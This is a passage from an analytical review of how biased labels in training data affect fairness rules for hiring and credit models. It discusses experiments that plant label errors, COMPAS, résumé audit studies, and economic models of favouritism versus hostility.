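In general, the common bar for two such groups is t / (1 − rv), where t is the intended bar. This also explains how Blum and Stangl can report full recovery. When η is 0.2, their applicants have a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, so a moderate rise in the bar affects nobody. With v = 0.6 and B at 25% of the data, the bar rises from 0.5 to 0.59, which every strong applicant still clears. With B at 75%, it rises to 0.91, which nobody clears. Real applicants' probabilities are spread across the range, so some would usually fall between the old bar and the new one.

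The problem disappears if the firm has a fixed number of places and fills them all. Constant flip rates don't change the order of applicants within a group. Under demographic parity, the firm takes the same top share of each group, so it selects the same people whether the labels are right or wrong. Equal opportunity gives the same protection against false negatives in B, and a rule requiring equal false positive rates gives it against false positives in A. In each case, only one pair of cutoffs both satisfies the rule and fills the places, and the errors don't change that pair.

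When the number of places isn't fixed, false positives in A should lower the cutoff for both groups. If the groups are otherwise identical, A makes up 75% of the combined population, and 20% of A's unqualified members are recorded as qualified, demographic parity gives both groups a cutoff of 0.41 instead of 0.5. Liao and Naghizadeh state in their appendix that cutoffs rise in this case too, but their formula for demographic parity implies that they fall.

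Liao and Naghizadeh show that if B's base rate is low enough, a slight false negative bias raises B's cutoff more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. So demographic parity may still cost the firm more, even though it withstands both errors. But a fairness rule gives the firm a reason to correct B's labels even if B is a small group, because errors in those labels then also affect decisions about A.

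### Tests on credit and income data

Liao and Naghizadeh tested these predictions on three datasets, treating the existing data as correct and then adding label errors. The first was the FICO credit score data from the previous section, in which an unconstrained lender ended up excluding all Black borrowers. They set the loss from a default at ten times the gain from a repaid loan, so a borrower needs an estimated 0.91 chance of repayment to be approved. A flip rate of just over 9% is therefore enough to exclude every Black borrower.

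Every fairness rule that Liao and Naghizadeh tried prevented this exclusion. Demographic parity and equal opportunity continued to hold on the original data as the errors increased. The gap in false positive rates, which the firm had kept below one percentage point in the recorded data, grew to about four. Equalized odds seemed to hold, contrary to the theory. They explain that the errors shrank the set of cutoffs satisfying equalized odds, but the true positive rates happened to determine the cutoffs that remained, and the errors did not distort those rates.

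The other two datasets describe people by many features instead of one score. Adult is a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, and Liao and Naghizadeh treated women as the disadvantaged group. German Credit classifies people as good or bad credit risks, and the disadvantaged group was people under 30. Liao and Naghizadeh trained logistic regressions under each rule and measured how far the rule was violated on unaltered test data. The table gives the slope of the straight line they fitted to the violation as the bias increased. A slope of 0.5 means the violation grows by about five percentage points for each ten-point rise in the bias level.

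| Rule | Adult, false negatives in B | Adult, false positives in A | German, false negatives in B | German, false positives in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

Demographic parity stayed close to zero throughout, and most of the other figures also fit the theory. Equal opportunity failed under false positives in the Adult data, which was by far the largest effect on a single rate. This is probably partly due to the number of errors. Most people in that dataset earn less than $50,000, so a given flip rate produces many more false positives among men than false negatives among women.

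The exception is the German data, where false positives in A should have broken equal opportunity but barely affected it. Liao and Naghizadeh give two reasons. Unqualified people over 30 made up 15% of the dataset, against 44% for qualified people over 30, so there were few labels to flip. The true positive rates also started at 92% and 85%, which left little room for them to rise. An error that breaks a rule in theory may therefore have little effect on it in a particular dataset, but an employer would have to know something about the true labels to predict this.

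In some of these tests, models trained on biased labels under a fairness rule were more accurate on the unaltered data than models trained without one. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the rule stopped the model from fitting the errors too closely.

### When a rule makes matters worse

Wang and colleagues warn that a fairness rule can harm the group whose labels are correct. They consider two otherwise identical groups, one with correct labels and one whose labels are flipped in both directions at the same rate. The noise mixes some unqualified people into the noisy group's recorded positives, which lowers that group's recorded true positive rate. If the model treats the groups alike, it can equalise the recorded rates only by selecting unqualified people as often as qualified ones.

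They found a milder version of this in the Adult data after flipping 30% of women's labels in both directions and leaving men's unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates during training brought the two groups' rates to within two percentage points of each other. But the false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%, and accuracy fell more for men, whose labels were correct (from 80% to 73%), than for women (from 92% to 88%).

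This result doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl, because the noise included false positives, which distort the rate that equal opportunity depends on. A fairness rule can fail when it doesn't suit the type of error in the record. Of the rules in the table above, only demographic parity withstands both types at once.

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for a model's true unfairness when it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels. For false negatives in B, the formula implies that the true positive rates will differ while the false positive rates stay equal, the opposite of Liao and Naghizadeh's result. It assumes that among people recorded as unqualified, the model selects those who are actually qualified no more often than the rest. That might be true of a model that had memorised its training labels, but it isn't generally true for new applicants, because a flipped label doesn't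 change anything in a qualified person's file. Liao and Naghizadeh's result is therefore correct for random flips.

### Audits when the errors aren't random

All the reassuring results so far assume that errors are random within a group. If managers mostly overlook qualified members of B from little-known universities, the remaining recorded positives no longer represent B's qualified members. Suppose B has 50 qualified graduates of famous universities and 50 of little-known ones, and 20 of the graduates of little-known universities are wrongly recorded as unqualified. A model selects 80% of the qualified graduates of famous universities and 40% of those from little-known ones. Its true positive rate for B is 60% on the true labels but 65% on the record. Satisfying equal opportunity on the record therefore no longer guarantees satisfying it on the true labels.

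Fogliato and colleagues drop the assumption that errors are random and calculate the best and worst cases. Their work concerns reoffending, but the method also applies to false positive labels in A. Suppose a hiring record lists 600 members of A as unqualified and 400 as qualified. A model selects 120 of the 600 and 300 of the 400, so its false positive rate appears to be 20% and its true positive rate 75%. Now suppose that 100 of the 400 were wrongly listed as qualified. The table shows the true rates, which depend on how many of those 100 the model selects.

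| False positives the model selects | True false positive rate | True true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 100 | 17% | 100% |
| 20 (errors at random) | 20% | 93% |
| All 100 | 31% | 67% |

An auditor who knows how many labels are wrong, but not which ones, can't narrow the range any further. The bottom of the table is probably closer to the truth than the top, because a manager who wrongly approves someone has often been swayed by an impressive file, and the model uses the same file.

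Fogliato and colleagues applied their bounds to COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score's errors were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones. Some readers thought the imbalance resulted from different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore supposed that a further 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. For most ways of dividing these people between the high-risk and low-risk categories, the gaps in error rates were larger than in the recorded data. No division made both error rates equal across the groups.

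Among white defendants recorded as reoffending, COMPAS had rated 48% as low risk. This error rate corresponds to the false positive rate in hiring. The true rate could be lower only if COMPAS flagged a larger share of the reoffenders who were never arrested than of those who were, which Fogliato and colleagues think unlikely.

*The Fragility of Fairness* reproduces these bounds by computer, which makes it easier to test other assumptions about the errors. The paper also warns that an analysis based on unrealistic assumptions can be dangerously reassuring. An auditor who assumed random errors in the hiring example would report a false positive rate of exactly 20% and have no reason to doubt it.

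### Calibration

Some employers may care less about error rates than about whether a score means the same thing for everyone. If a model gives two applicants a 60% chance of being qualified, they should be equally likely to be qualified, regardless of group. Statisticians call this equal calibration, or group sufficiency.

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that when flip rates differ between groups, equal calibration on the recorded labels generally means unequal calibration on the true labels. The formulas for effective bars show why. If 20% of B's qualified members are recorded as unqualified, a score of 0.6 means a true probability of 0.75 in B and 0.6 in A. If instead 20% of A's unqualified members are recorded as qualified, the same score means 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B. In both cases, a member of B is more likely to be qualified than a member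 of A with the same score.

The theorem allows exceptions where the flip rates differ but the difference does not affect the model's scores. For one-sided errors, the groups' true rates match only at a score of 0 for false negatives in B, and only at a score of 1 for false positives in A. If the flip rates are the same in both groups, equal calibration on the recorded labels carries over to the true labels.

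Models trained without a fairness rule tend towards equal calibration on the record, so an employer who checks only the record will usually find nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues propose a training penalty that uses each group's flip rates to estimate and reduce the true calibration gap. They tested it on data with planted errors, supplied the true flip rates, and used correct labels to help choose among versions of the model. On Adult, adding the penalty to a standard training method cut the average calibration gap from 0.029 to 0.016, close to the 0.013 of a model trained on correct labels. On data about which law students pass the bar exam, it cut the gap from 0.108 to 0.072, still four times the 0.018 achieved with correct labels. An employer would have to estimate the flip rates, which Zhang and colleagues note is impossible in general without further information or assumptions.

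## Experiments that plant label errors in existing data

Formulas describe what label errors do to an ideal model with plenty of data. To see the effect on ordinary software, researchers add errors to an existing dataset. They treat its original labels as true and set some records aside for testing. In the remaining records they flip some labels, for example turning 20% of B's positives into negatives, and train a model on them. They then test the model on the records they set aside, which keep their original labels.

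The people, their features and the learning method stay the same from one flip rate to the next, so a consistent change in who gets selected must come from the flips. Leaving the test labels untouched also matters, because results measured on biased data can mislead. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) built software for such experiments, described in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. In one demonstration they removed more and more of one group's records from training and then applied a fairness method. The method seemed to help more as the bias grew when they tested it on the biased data, but it hardly helped at all on the untouched data.

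These experiments can also show how much data is needed for a theorem's result to hold in practice. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain conditions, equalized odds recovers the best classifier when some of B's qualified members are missing from the record. When Akpinar and colleagues simulated this case, a model constrained by equalized odds agreed with the best classifier on 84% of test cases with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. At 3,000 records, a model with no fairness rule did better when 20% or fewer of B's qualified members were missing. The simulated task was hard, since even the best classifier was wrong about 40% of people. But many employers have far fewer than 30,000 past applicants to learn from.

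The design's weak point is its assumption that the original labels are true. Suppose a dataset already records 10% of B's qualified members as unqualified, and a researcher flips 20% of the remaining positives. The share of B's qualified members recorded as unqualified is then 28%, and the test labels, which the researcher left unchanged, still contain the original errors. Akpinar and colleagues therefore recommend using synthetic data unless the researcher understands the biases in the real data well. Legast, Fouss and Calders instead plant errors in real datasets that show little discrimination to begin with.

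Researchers usually flip labels at random within a group, but real managers' mistakes may not be random. Researchers also choose the flip rate, so an experiment can show the effects of a 20% rate but not whether any employer's data has that rate.

### False negatives in eight pairings of data and group

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, by Marina Ceccon and colleagues, is one of the broadest of these experiments. It uses seven datasets, one of them twice with different groups. Five cover income, employment, credit, reoffending and local crime rates, and two consist of medical images, but none records hiring decisions.

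Ceccon and colleagues flipped 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group, B, to negative and left group A's labels alone, so they planted only false negatives. They didn't give the models group membership as an input. They trained each model ten times and measured the gap in true positive rates (A's minus B's). The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression, or for a neural network where the data are images. The second column shows how well the other features reveal a person's group, on a scale explained below.

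| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | Group AUC | Gap, no flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays (women) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult (unmarried people) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Crime (non-white) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Adult (women) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images (dark skin) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
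| German credit (25 and under) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS (Black defendants) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment (non-white) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

In the Adult income data, women's true positive rate fell from 53% to 40% when a fifth of their positive labels were flipped to negative, and to 5% when all of them were. Men's rate stayed at about 60%, so flipping a fifth of women's positives widened the gap between the two rates from 8 points to 21. That changes less than 1% of all the training labels, because women make up about a third of the dataset and only 11% of them earn over $50,000.

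The results for Crime and German credit varied a lot between repeats, and their increases at the 20% flip rate could easily be chance. At that rate, the increase was statistically significant in four pairings, which were both versions of Adult and both sets of medical images. COMPAS and Folktables never showed a significant increase, even when every positive label was flipped.

### Why proxies make the difference

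Ceccon and colleagues attribute the contrast to proxies. They trained a second model to predict each person's group from the other features and scored it by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that, given one random person from each group, the model rates the person from the target group as more likely to belong to it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

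The four pairings with an AUC above 0.9 also have the four largest gaps when every positive label is flipped. This fits the earlier algebra for models that don't take group as an input, where weak proxies spread the harm from B's label errors to members of A.

In the COMPAS data, where a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend within two years, flipping every Black defendant's positive label also harmed white defendants, whose labels were unchanged. The true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. Checking only the gap between the groups would have missed this damage, because the gap shrank slightly, from about 17 percentage points to 15. A different kind of model, a support vector classifier, had a true positive rate of zero for both groups, so it had no gap.

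Folktables had weak proxies too, but white people's true positive rate fell only from 83% to 75%. Group size probably explains much of why the drop was small. Non-white people are 11% of that dataset and about half of them are employed, so flipping all their positive labels changes under 6% of the total. When a model can't separate the groups, it learns from their records together, so errors in a small group's labels have less effect.

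Comparing datasets can't prove that proxies are responsible, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues also removed features from Adult and Folktables one at a time, starting with the feature most closely tied to group, and retrained the model after each removal. The flips widened the gap less as group became harder to predict from the remaining features, and this decline was larger in Adult. This is better evidence, though removing a feature also removes any information it carried about income or employment.

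Job applications probably belong near the top of the table, if the admissions files that Isley and colleagues studied are any guide.

### Leaving a group out of the training data

Ceccon and colleagues tested a common explanation for unfair models, that the training data contain too few members of the disadvantaged group. They deleted 20%, 80% or all of that group's training records without flipping any labels. The gap hardly changed in most pairings. For women in the Adult dataset, it stayed at 8 or 9 points when 20% or 80% of their records were deleted, and rose to 21 points when all were deleted. Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels also produced a 21-point gap.

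They then compared two faulty training sets, one that included the disadvantaged group with 20% of its positives flipped and one that left the group out. Leaving the group out gave it a higher true positive rate in seven of the eight pairings. The gain was one point for women in Adult and for Folktables, 15 points for unmarried people in Adult and 17 points for COMPAS. In the chest X-rays, the rate for women was one point lower when they were left out.

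A group could do better when it is absent from the training data because a model trained only on A applies what it learned about A to B. This works fairly well if the same qualifications mean much the same thing in both groups, and it may be better than learning from bad labels. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups first to test a model, and only then to train it. For an employer, I think the narrower lesson is that collecting more records of B from the same biased managers may not help B.

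### The trade-off between fairness and accuracy

Researchers often report that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan suspected that this was partly because researchers measure accuracy against biased labels. The example from the previous section shows how that can happen. There, B had 125 strong applicants, of whom 100 were qualified but only 40 were recorded as qualified. The table compares a model that selects strong applicants from both groups with one that selects them only from A.

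| Model | Accuracy on the record | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selects strong applicants from A and B | 75.5% | 80% |
| Selects strong applicants from A only | 80% | 72.5% |

On the record, fairness seems to cost 4.5 points of accuracy. In truth it gains 7.5.

Wick and colleagues looked for this reversal in a simulated dataset and in COMPAS, where they treated the existing labels as true and planted errors in them. Their design mixes false negatives in group B with false positives in group A, and a single setting controls how often errors occur. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, which is a test of demographic parity.

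When the models were scored on the true labels, the fairer ones were more accurate than a model trained without any fairness rule, and the gap grew as label errors increased. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate when scored on the biased labels, as earlier studies had found.

This result depends on an assumption that Wick and colleagues built into the data, that both groups have the same base rate. Under that assumption, enforcing demographic parity pushes the model towards the true labels. The base rates in COMPAS differ, so they resampled the test data to make them equal. When they left the base rates unequal, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy even on the true labels, until there were enough planted errors for it to help. The experiment therefore shows only that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be an illusion. An employer would need to know the true base rates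 to tell whether it is one in their own data.

Reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), had a similar reservation about the evidence. According to the meta-review, they found the experimental validation lacking but accepted the paper because its ideas were unusually interesting.

### Wrong labels and missing people

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics behind these results. They compared label bias with selection bias, in which people are missing from the data at a rate that depends on their group and true label.

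As the previous section showed, label errors don't change a model's selection rates, so demographic parity remains a sensible target if the true base rates are equal. But when many of B's qualified members are missing from the data, demographic parity among the remaining people overcorrects in B's favour.

Wick and colleagues saw this overshoot in their runs and avoided it by measuring selection rates on a separate, representative set of people without labels. An employer could try the same if it keeps every application it receives, including those that nobody assessed.

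Favier and colleagues also explain why reweighing, a popular remedy, suits data with missing people better than data with wrong labels. Reweighing counts some records more heavily than others until both groups have the same share of positives. Suppose half of group B are strong applicants, of whom 80% are qualified, and half are average applicants, of whom 50% are qualified. Group A is much larger, but the same share of its members are qualified as in B, 65%. The table shows what a model would learn about B if half of B's qualified members were missing from the data, and what it would learn if half were mislabelled instead.

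| B's applicants | Truly qualified | Half missing | Half missing, reweighed | Half mislabelled | Half mislabelled, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 67% | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Average | 50% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 56% |

When people are missing from the data, strong and average applicants lose the same fraction of their positives and keep all their negatives, so counting each remaining positive twice restores the original proportions. When people are mislabelled, positives become negatives. Strong applicants gain the most false negatives because they had the most positives to lose, and no single weight can correct this for both strong and average applicants. Reweighing gets B's overall average right but still underrates its strong applicants and now overrates its average ones.

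This is consistent with Blum and Stangl's proof that a similar reweighting recovers the best classifier from data with false negatives. Their result only requires that strong applicants end up above one half and weak ones below it. With a bar of 0.75, the strong applicants in the table would still lose their places.

The experiments support the theory less clearly. Wick and colleagues report that reweighing overcompensated under selection bias, although Favier and colleagues read the earlier results as showing that it dealt with selection bias and failed on label bias. Wick and colleagues also kept label bias at 20% in those runs, so they never tested selection bias alone. In simulations by Favier and colleagues, reweighing fell short on both kinds of bias. They had no theoretical explanation for why it did poorly on selection bias, but they suspected that random forests, the type of model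 they used, respond weakly to weights.

### Can a record reveal its own errors?

Planting errors in data shows what would follow if the data were wrong in a particular way. Favier and colleagues ask whether the data could have become wrong in that way. One of their invented datasets lists how many men and women with each degree received a positive label.

| Highest degree | Men labelled positive | Women labelled positive |
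|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

At every level, women's rate is two thirds of men's. Random false negatives would produce this pattern if men and women with the same degree were equally qualified and the record missed a third of the qualified women.

The same numbers rule out the explanation that men and women have equal base rates overall and random label errors cause the whole gap. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so random errors can't have mislabeled more than a third of the qualified women as unqualified. Overall, 27% of women are labeled qualified, so their true rate is at most 41%, while the men's rate is 71%.

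With samples this small, a real employer couldn't be so sure. The first explanation fits the record, but the record would look the same if women with a given degree really were less often qualified. Ceccon and colleagues face the same problem. They propose a warning measure that compares how well a model separates positives from negatives in each group. In most of their datasets, the measure rose as they planted more false negatives, but they concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

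### Errors made by people

A more realistic experiment would use mistakes that people made in real decisions. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) present a dataset with two labels for each person, the one the person deserves and one from decision makers who were biased against men. A researcher can train a model on the biased labels and test how well it predicts the deserved ones. Lenders and Calders argue in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions.

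With such a dataset, researchers don't have to assume that errors are random. They can also count the errors directly, since every person has both labels. Because men are the disfavoured group, researchers could also detect a method that just assumes women's labels need correcting. But one dataset can't represent the range of biases across employers, and somebody still had to decide which label each person deserved.

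### The direction that researchers seldom test

Few experiments plant only false positives in A. Liao and Naghizadeh's runs, described in the previous section, are the clearest example. Ceccon and colleagues change only B's labels, from positive to negative. Favier and colleagues define label bias so that it can include undeserved positives for the favoured group, but they report all label bias as a single condition.

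Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, use the error-planting method of Wick and colleagues on photographs of faces. Under ordinary training on one dataset, doubling the bias from 0.2 to 0.4 widened the gap in selection rates from 17 to 39 percentage points. They don't report the two directions of label error separately, so their results don't show how much of the increase came from each.

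The table of eight pairings above therefore has no counterpart for false positives. Mathematically, strong proxies should matter there too. The experiments also set no limit on how many people a model can select, so they leave out competition for limited places, which is the main way A's false positives harm B.

Anyone who runs the missing experiment will also have to decide whether to flip equal percentages or equal numbers of women's positive labels and men's negative labels. In the Adult dataset, flipping about 1.6% of men's negatives would create as many errors as flipping 20% of women's positives.

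## Field experiments on employers: a gap with two readings

An audit study can rule out real differences between groups of applicants as the explanation for a gap in callbacks, which an employer's own records usually cannot do. Researchers invent applicants, randomly assign the trait they want to study, and keep the rest of each résumé comparable. They send the résumés to real job openings and count the callbacks. Because the trait is assigned at random, résumés with and without it are equally strong on average. A difference in callbacks too large to be luck must therefore come from how employers responded to the trait.

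Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) ran a large field experiment on age. They sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in 11 US cities, about three per opening, for jobs in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. The fictitious applicants were 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66 years old. Employers called back the middle group 18% less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35% less often.

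Audits of race reach a similar scale. For *Minimum Wages and Racial Differences in Hiring*, Brandon, Holz and colleagues (2022) sent 35,000 applications around the time of three minimum wage increases. Before the increases, applicants with distinctively Black names were 19% less likely to get a callback than equally qualified applicants with distinctively white names.

These studies measure a difference in treatment, but they don't show which group employers treated wrongly. Employers may have passed over Black applicants who deserved a callback, or called white applicants who didn't, or both.

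### The same gap as false negatives or false positives

Sariola and colleagues, including Button, merged the two older groups in the age study. By their count, employers called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (18.7%) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14.0%). They don't calculate how many labels are wrong in each direction, but their counts are enough to do so if both groups deserved the same callback rate. The table gives the results for three possible rates. Because the applicants were fictitious and never did the job, "deserved" here means what a fair employer would have decided.

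| Callback rate both groups deserved | Older applicants wrongly passed over | Flip rate, ρ_B | Younger applicants wrongly called | Flip rate, ρ_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% (the younger group's rate) | 1,186 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 15.6% (the overall rate) | 408 | 10% | 408 | 3.6% |
| 14.0% (the older group's rate) | 0 | 0% | 622 | 5.4% |

All three rows produce exactly the same record, although the flip rates differ widely.

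In other audits, the percentage gap in callback rates gives both readings. If the favoured group's rate is right, the gap equals the disfavoured group's flip rate. If the disfavoured group's rate is right, the gap equals the share of the favoured group's callbacks that were undeserved. In the audit by Brandon and colleagues, either employers missed 19% of the Black applicants who deserved a callback, or 19% of the white applicants' callbacks were undeserved, or some mixture of the two occurred.

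The right callback rate may also lie outside the range in the table. If a fair employer would have called a quarter of all the applicants, real employers overlooked 44% of the deserving older applicants and 25% of the deserving younger ones. The counts are also net figures. Some employers may prefer older applicants, and their errors would offset part of the gap, so there may be more wrong labels than the table shows.

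The original three age groups narrow the possible explanations a little. If employers had favored only the youngest applicants and treated everyone else alike, the middle and oldest groups would have had similar callback rates, but they did not. However, the same pattern would appear whether employers liked applicants more the younger they were or disliked them more the older they were.

A model trained on this record makes the same predictions whichever row is true, but the correction it needs depends on the row. If errors are random within each group and the employer sets a bar of 0.2, the formulas for effective bars imply that older applicants need a true probability of about 0.27 under the first row. Under the last row, older applicants face the intended bar of 0.2, and younger ones need only about 0.15.

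The choice of fairness rule depends on the same unknown, since equal opportunity suits the first row and equal false positive rates suit the last. Demographic parity suits any row, but its justification is that the groups have equal base rates. An audit's invented applicants have equal base rates by design, but an employer's real applicants may not.

### Repairing callbacks with "virtual twins"

Sariola and colleagues used the audit to test a way of correcting labels, which first required estimating how much age had mattered for each applicant. They trained a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age group. They then made two predictions for each applicant, one with the age set to "younger" and one with it set to "older", with everything else unchanged. The altered copy is the applicant's virtual twin. If a résumé's predicted chance of a callback is 24% with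 the younger age and 15% with the older one, the estimated benefit of being younger is 9 percentage points.

The repair then changes labels in pairs, removing the callback of the younger applicant who seems to have benefited most from age and giving one to an older applicant who had none, until the two groups' callback rates match. On the full dataset this would take about 408 pairs, as in the middle row of the table.

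The audit's design determines the size of the callback gap, but not how many labels to change. Sariola and colleagues argue that it does determine the number, because comparable résumés should get equal callback rates. But giving 1,186 more callbacks to older applicants would equalize the rates, and so would taking 622 away from younger ones. Changing equal numbers of labels in each group keeps the total number of callbacks constant, which may suit an employer with a fixed number of interviews, but it still relies on an assumption about which errors employers made.

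The choice of individuals also has problems. The printed algorithm picks the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated benefit from being younger, who are the people whose age hurt them least. This looks like a slip in the paper, since the stated aim is to change the labels that age most likely decided. The features may also hide part of the age effect. Sariola and colleagues list 18 of them in their extended version, including typing speed, volunteering, whether the application contains two typos, and the résumé's type, with categories such as "young", "middle" and "old". If a twin changes age but keeps the type, the comparison can miss whatever the forest learned from the type.

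To test the repair, they compared it with a common fairness method that randomly deletes older applicants without callbacks until the groups' callback rates match in the training data. From the counts above, that would delete about 6,300 of 21,945 people. Each model then selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest predictions, roughly the share that employers had called back. They measured unfairness as the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, so a positive gap favours younger applicants.

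A random forest trained on the unaltered data had a gap of 3.8 points on the original labels. The next table gives the gaps for the two corrected training sets, in percentage points. For the last column, Sariola and colleagues removed older applicants who had received callbacks until the difference in callback rates was about 10 points, roughly double the original.

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap, original data | Gap, difference doubled |
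|---|---|---|---|
| Rates equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| Repaired with virtual twins | Repaired | 1.7 | 4.9 |

The first two rows describe models trained in the same way. They seem to favour older applicants slightly on the original labels, but younger ones on the repaired labels. Deleting records balances the callback rates, but the model still learns from the undeserved callbacks and rejections that remain in the data. The gap on repaired labels was 9.5 points with a neural network, which is the "roughly 10%" disparity that Sariola and colleagues report as their main finding. With a random forest, the gap was less than half that.

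How much the measured gap changes also depends on which labels are corrected. In their earlier hypothetical example, correcting both age groups' labels raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.3125. Correcting only the 20 younger applicants' labels would have raised it to 0.175, and correcting only the 20 older applicants' labels would have raised it to about 0.24.

The bottom row of the results is weaker evidence than it looks. The same method repaired both the training labels and the test labels, which gives a model trained on the repaired labels an advantage in the test. Sariola and colleagues also don't report how the model trained on unaltered data does on the repaired test labels, so we can't tell whether deleting records helped.

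The models predicted callbacks poorly. On the unaltered data, the AUC was 0.576 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Because the forest barely predicts who gets called, an estimate of how age affected a particular applicant must be very uncertain. Training on repaired labels lowered the AUC by about 0.01.

In another experiment, Sariola and colleagues imitated an ordinary applicant pool, where qualifications may differ by age. Speaking Spanish raised an applicant's chance of a callback. The audit had spread this skill evenly across ages, so they removed résumés until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The neural network trained on data equalised by deletion had a gap of −11 points on the original labels and +27 on the repaired ones. But a fair employer who needed Spanish speakers would call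 more of the younger applicants in this pool, so equal callback rates are no longer clearly the right target, and the repaired labels may exaggerate the bias.

Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of applicants' true quality, that they used a single dataset, and that the repair may introduce new biases through the labels it picks.

### Favouritism and hostility

The two readings of an audit roughly match two motives. Employers may favour younger applicants and call some they would otherwise reject, or they may dislike older applicants and reject some they would otherwise call. Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, complain that economists nearly always assume the motive is dislike. They write that researchers measure only the difference between groups, so the minority could just as easily be getting normal treatment while the majority is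 favoured.

Gary Becker's 1957 theory of discrimination, the standard starting point in economics, describes an employer who acts as if Black workers cost more than their wage. Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, reworked the theory for an employer who acts as if white workers cost less. Salamanca and Feld (2016), in *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market*, put both motives into one model. If Black and white workers are equally productive and earn wages W_b and W_w, the employer hires only Black workers when

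W_b / W_w < (1 − d_w) / (1 + d_b),

where d_b is the strength of the employer's distaste for Black workers and d_w the strength of the favouritism towards white ones.

Suppose Black workers earn 90% of what white workers earn. An employer with a distaste of 0.10 and no favouritism hires Black workers, because the right-hand side is 0.91, which is above 0.90. An employer with a distaste of 0.02 and favouritism of 0.10 hires white workers, because the right-hand side is 0.88. The employer with the greater distaste hires Black workers, so hiring decisions alone don't reveal the motive.

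Goldberg's argument for separating the motives concerns which firms survive. In a simplified example, a firm has ten workers and revenue of 1,200, and each worker costs 90 if Black and 100 if white. A neutral owner hires Black workers and makes a profit of 300. An owner with a distaste of 0.2 hires white workers and makes 200. Both would gain if a neutral buyer bought this owner's firm for 250. An owner with favouritism of 0.2 also makes 200, but values employing white workers as much as another 200 in profit. That owner wouldn't sell for less than 400, but the firm is worth only 300 to a neutral buyer.

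Competition should therefore drive out owners who are hostile to one group but not owners who favour another, so favouritism more easily explains a racial wage gap that lasts for decades. This is a good argument about owners, who pay for their own preferences. It is less convincing for callbacks, because a recruiter who throws away older applicants' résumés usually bears none of the cost and nobody can buy the recruiter out.

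Survey data suggest that the two attitudes are at least distinct. Salamanca and Feld cite the US General Social Survey, in which the correlation between how close people feel to white people and how close they feel to Black people is about +0.24. If favouring one group were the same as disliking the other, the correlation would be near −1.

In *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some*, Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) go further and argue that favouritism towards one's own group now causes more discrimination in the United States than hostility towards others. Some of their evidence comes from laboratory studies in which people divide money between members of arbitrary groups. In one such study, participants could reward their own group without taking anything from the other. On average, they cared more about paying their own group extra than about paying the other group less.

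They also cite field experiments on helping. In the first, from 1971, callers with recognisably Black or white accents pretended to have dialled a wrong number, said their car had broken down and they had no coins left, and asked the person who answered to ring a mechanic. White people helped 65% of white callers and 53% of Black callers. Few of those who refused can have felt much hostility towards a stranger on the phone. But the experiment has the same limitation as a hiring audit, because no caller had an accent that didn't indicate race.

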